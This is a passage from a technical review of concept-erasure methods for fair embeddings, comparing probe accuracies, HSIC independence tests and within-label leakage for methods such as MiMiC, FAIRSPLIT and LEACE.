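A near-chance probe result shows only that one kind of classifier, with the training it received, did not recover S. When Akbari and colleagues replaced Obliviator's rounds with a single, deeper network, neural network probes performed at chance, but a support vector machine was right about 80% of the time. After they reduced the number of dimensions with Obliviator's second step, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine, so the information had already been present in a form that was hard for the neural networks to learn.

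Simai and colleagues found a similar case when testing steering methods, which modify a model's internal states to change its output. Probes detected toxic prompts from the original states of the language model Qwen2.5-7B with 86.8% accuracy. After the MiMiC method matched the means and covariances of toxic and non-toxic states, new probes reached only 71.3%. When the researchers then applied the inverse of MiMiC's map, accuracy rose to 84.9%. Inverting a map cannot add information, so the probes trained on MiMiC's output had understated the achievable accuracy by at least 13 points.

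Using several kinds of probe reduces this risk. Simai and colleagues tested their own method on BERT embeddings with three more probes: a four-layer neural network, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar examples.

| Dataset | Chance | Neural network | Support vector machine | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
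| Bias in Bios | 53.7% | 55.6% | 54.3% | 56.8% |
| DIAL-Mention | 50.1% | 52.9% | 56.0% | 57.3% |
| DIAL-Sentiment | 63.1% | 64.1% | 63.8% | 62.4% |

No probe was best on all three datasets. On DIAL-Mention, the nearest-neighbour classifier exceeded chance by 7 points and the neural network by less than 3. The groups in that dataset are the same size, so a decision rule that followed the nearest-neighbour classifier would have a parity gap of about 15 points.

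When the groups differ in size, even the best possible probe can perform at chance despite a large gap, as in the earlier example with the 1% group. In DIAL-Sentiment, the smaller group has 37% of the tweets. If a rule approved all of those and 58.5% of the larger group's tweets, the gap would be 41 points, and the best possible probe could still perform at chance. For Bias in Bios, the same calculation gives a gap of about 14 points. Balanced accuracy does not have this problem, because the best possible balanced accuracy is above 50% whenever the groups' distributions differ.

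Akbari and colleagues also report that a five-layer network could not fit its own training data after erasure. They argue that if a flexible classifier cannot memorise the labels, the two groups must overlap. This is suggestive, but a network may also fail to fit because it is difficult to train, as in the single-network case above. The test also depends on the choice of classifier, since a one-nearest-neighbour classifier fits the training labels perfectly if no two embeddings are identical, even when Z and S are independent.

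### Testing the erased embeddings for independence

Simai and colleagues also ran permutation tests on held-out tweets, using HSIC with a Gaussian kernel on Z and a one-hot kernel on S. They tested 20 separate subsamples of each size at the 5% significance level. The table shows how many of the 20 tests at each size rejected independence.

| Dataset | Embeddings | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
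|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL-Mention | Original BERT | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| DIAL-Mention | After erasure | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| DIAL-Sentiment | Original BERT | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| DIAL-Sentiment | After erasure | 0 | 4 | 10 |

If the erased embeddings were independent of race, about one test in 20 would reject by chance, and the probability of ten or more rejections would be roughly 1 in 90 million. The erased embeddings therefore still depend on race, even on DIAL-Sentiment, where every probe was within about a point of chance. An auditor with only 1,000 tweets would have found no evidence of this dependence.

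HSIC on held-out data was at least 84 times lower than for the original embeddings on DIAL-Mention and 67 times lower on DIAL-Sentiment. A drop in HSIC does not imply a proportional drop in what predictors can recover. The test also uses the same kind of kernel as the training penalty, so it may miss the same patterns. This is a particular concern here because Z has 512 coordinates. Simai and colleagues did not run the test on the biographies, where they report their main result.

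### Splitting the embedding

*FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) divides an embedding's coordinates into a "Fair Space", which the classifier uses, and a "Sensitive Space", which it ignores. A coordinate belongs to the Fair Space if it varies less among people with the same label than among people with the same sensitive attribute. Training lowers the HSIC between the Fair Space and the sensitive attribute, and raises the HSIC between the Sensitive Space and that attribute.

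The method comes with a guarantee. For a classifier whose last layer is linear, with K outputs and weights no larger than B, the difference between two groups' average scores is at most

c·B·√(K·d)·√HSIC,

where d is the number of coordinates in the Fair Space and c is at most √2 divided by the share of the smallest group. The last layer forms weighted sums of the coordinates, so if each coordinate has little covariance with S, the scores do too.

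This formula uses HSIC with linear kernels, but the training penalty uses a Gaussian kernel on the embedding. Shkabrii and colleagues argue that driving the Gaussian HSIC to zero gives independence, which also makes the linear HSIC zero. This holds at exactly zero, but a small Gaussian HSIC does not guarantee a small linear one. Suppose Z has a standard deviation of 1,000 in both groups, and a mean of 0 in one and 1,000 in the other. With groups of equal size and σ = 1, the Gaussian HSIC is about 0.00004, while the linear HSIC is 125,000.

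The guarantee also does not cover yes-or-no decisions. In the coin example, every linear score has the same average in both groups, but a rule that accepts everyone with Z above 1.36 approves 25% of the wide group and 9% of the narrow one.

On the Adult census data, the method reduced the parity gap between men and women from 19.4 to 1.0 points, while average precision, a measure of how well the scores rank people, fell from 76.7 to 72.9. On celebrity photographs with attractiveness as the label, it reduced the gap from 52.8 to 18.3 points. Penalising HSIC on the whole embedding, without splitting it, lowered the gap only to 26.6.

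These results are for one classifier per embedding. Shkabrii and colleagues acknowledge that a nonlinear probe can still recover the attribute from the Fair Space. The remaining 18.3-point gap also implies this, since someone who saw only the classifier's decisions could guess gender with 59% balanced accuracy.

### The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, which appeared at ICLR 2026, replaces HSIC with another comparison of kernel averages and applies it to a model's predictions. Let A and B be the average kernel values between two people from the same group, one for each group, and C the average between people from different groups. MMD² is A + B − 2C, whereas the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty is

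ln(A·B/C²).

One method measures the angle between the groups' average feature vectors. With a Gaussian kernel, the angle is zero only when the groups have the same distribution.

Taking a ratio cancels any factor common to all three averages, but the penalty still depends on the bandwidth. If a model's scores followed the coin example, the penalty with σ = 1 would be 0.14. Dividing the scores by 10 would lower it to 0.0004 without removing any information. And since the penalty applies only to predictions, the representation behind them could still reveal the sensitive attribute even if the penalty were zero.

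### Leakage within task labels

Erasing S across a whole population can leave it recoverable among people with the same task label Y. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that some such leakage is unavoidable under common conditions. Suppose Y and S are binary and associated, and an eraser such as LEACE gives the two groups defined by S the same mean embedding. If the embedding still carries any linear information about Y, the groups' means must differ within at least one label.

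The reason is short. Suppose instead that the groups had the same mean within each label, m₀ when Y = 0 and m₁ when Y = 1. Let π₀ and π₁ be the shares of positive labels in the two groups. The difference between the groups' overall means would then be

(π₁ − π₀)·(m₁ − m₀).

Y and S are associated, so the first factor is not zero. The overall means can therefore be equal only if m₁ = m₀, and then the embedding has no linear information about Y.

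For example, suppose 80% of the group with S = 1 and 20% of the group with S = 0 have a positive label (Y = 1), and Z has mean Y − 0.6·S given Y and S. Z then averages 0.2 in both groups, so a linear probe for S across the whole population finds nothing. But among people with the same label, Z averages 0.6 lower for those with S = 1, so anyone who knows the label can use Z to help predict S.

The result also applies to methods that aim for full independence, such as Obliviator and the autoencoder, because independence implies equal means. With 28 professions, the differences between labels can cancel out, so leakage within professions is possible but no longer inevitable.

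He and colleagues looked for this leakage in embeddings from four vision models, using 85 pairs of attributes from celebrity photographs. After LEACE, S could still be recovered among images with the same label for all four models. Tests that ignored the label understated the leakage more when the two attributes were more strongly associated.

They also studied chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the label and the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment, as the attribute. After LEACE, an attack that ignored the diagnosis predicted chest tubes less accurately than guessing from the diagnosis alone. Probes could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, so an auditor who ran only the first attack might have wrongly concluded that the embeddings added nothing beyond the diagnosis.

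TC-LEACE, an alternative to LEACE, equalises the groups' means within each label. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the linear task performance that LEACE had lost, but leakage within diagnoses stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's, so there was no clear gain in protection. Equal means within labels guarantee only that a linear probe trained within each label performs at chance on the data used to fit the eraser. An auditor therefore needs new patients and nonlinear probes to measure the remaining leakage.
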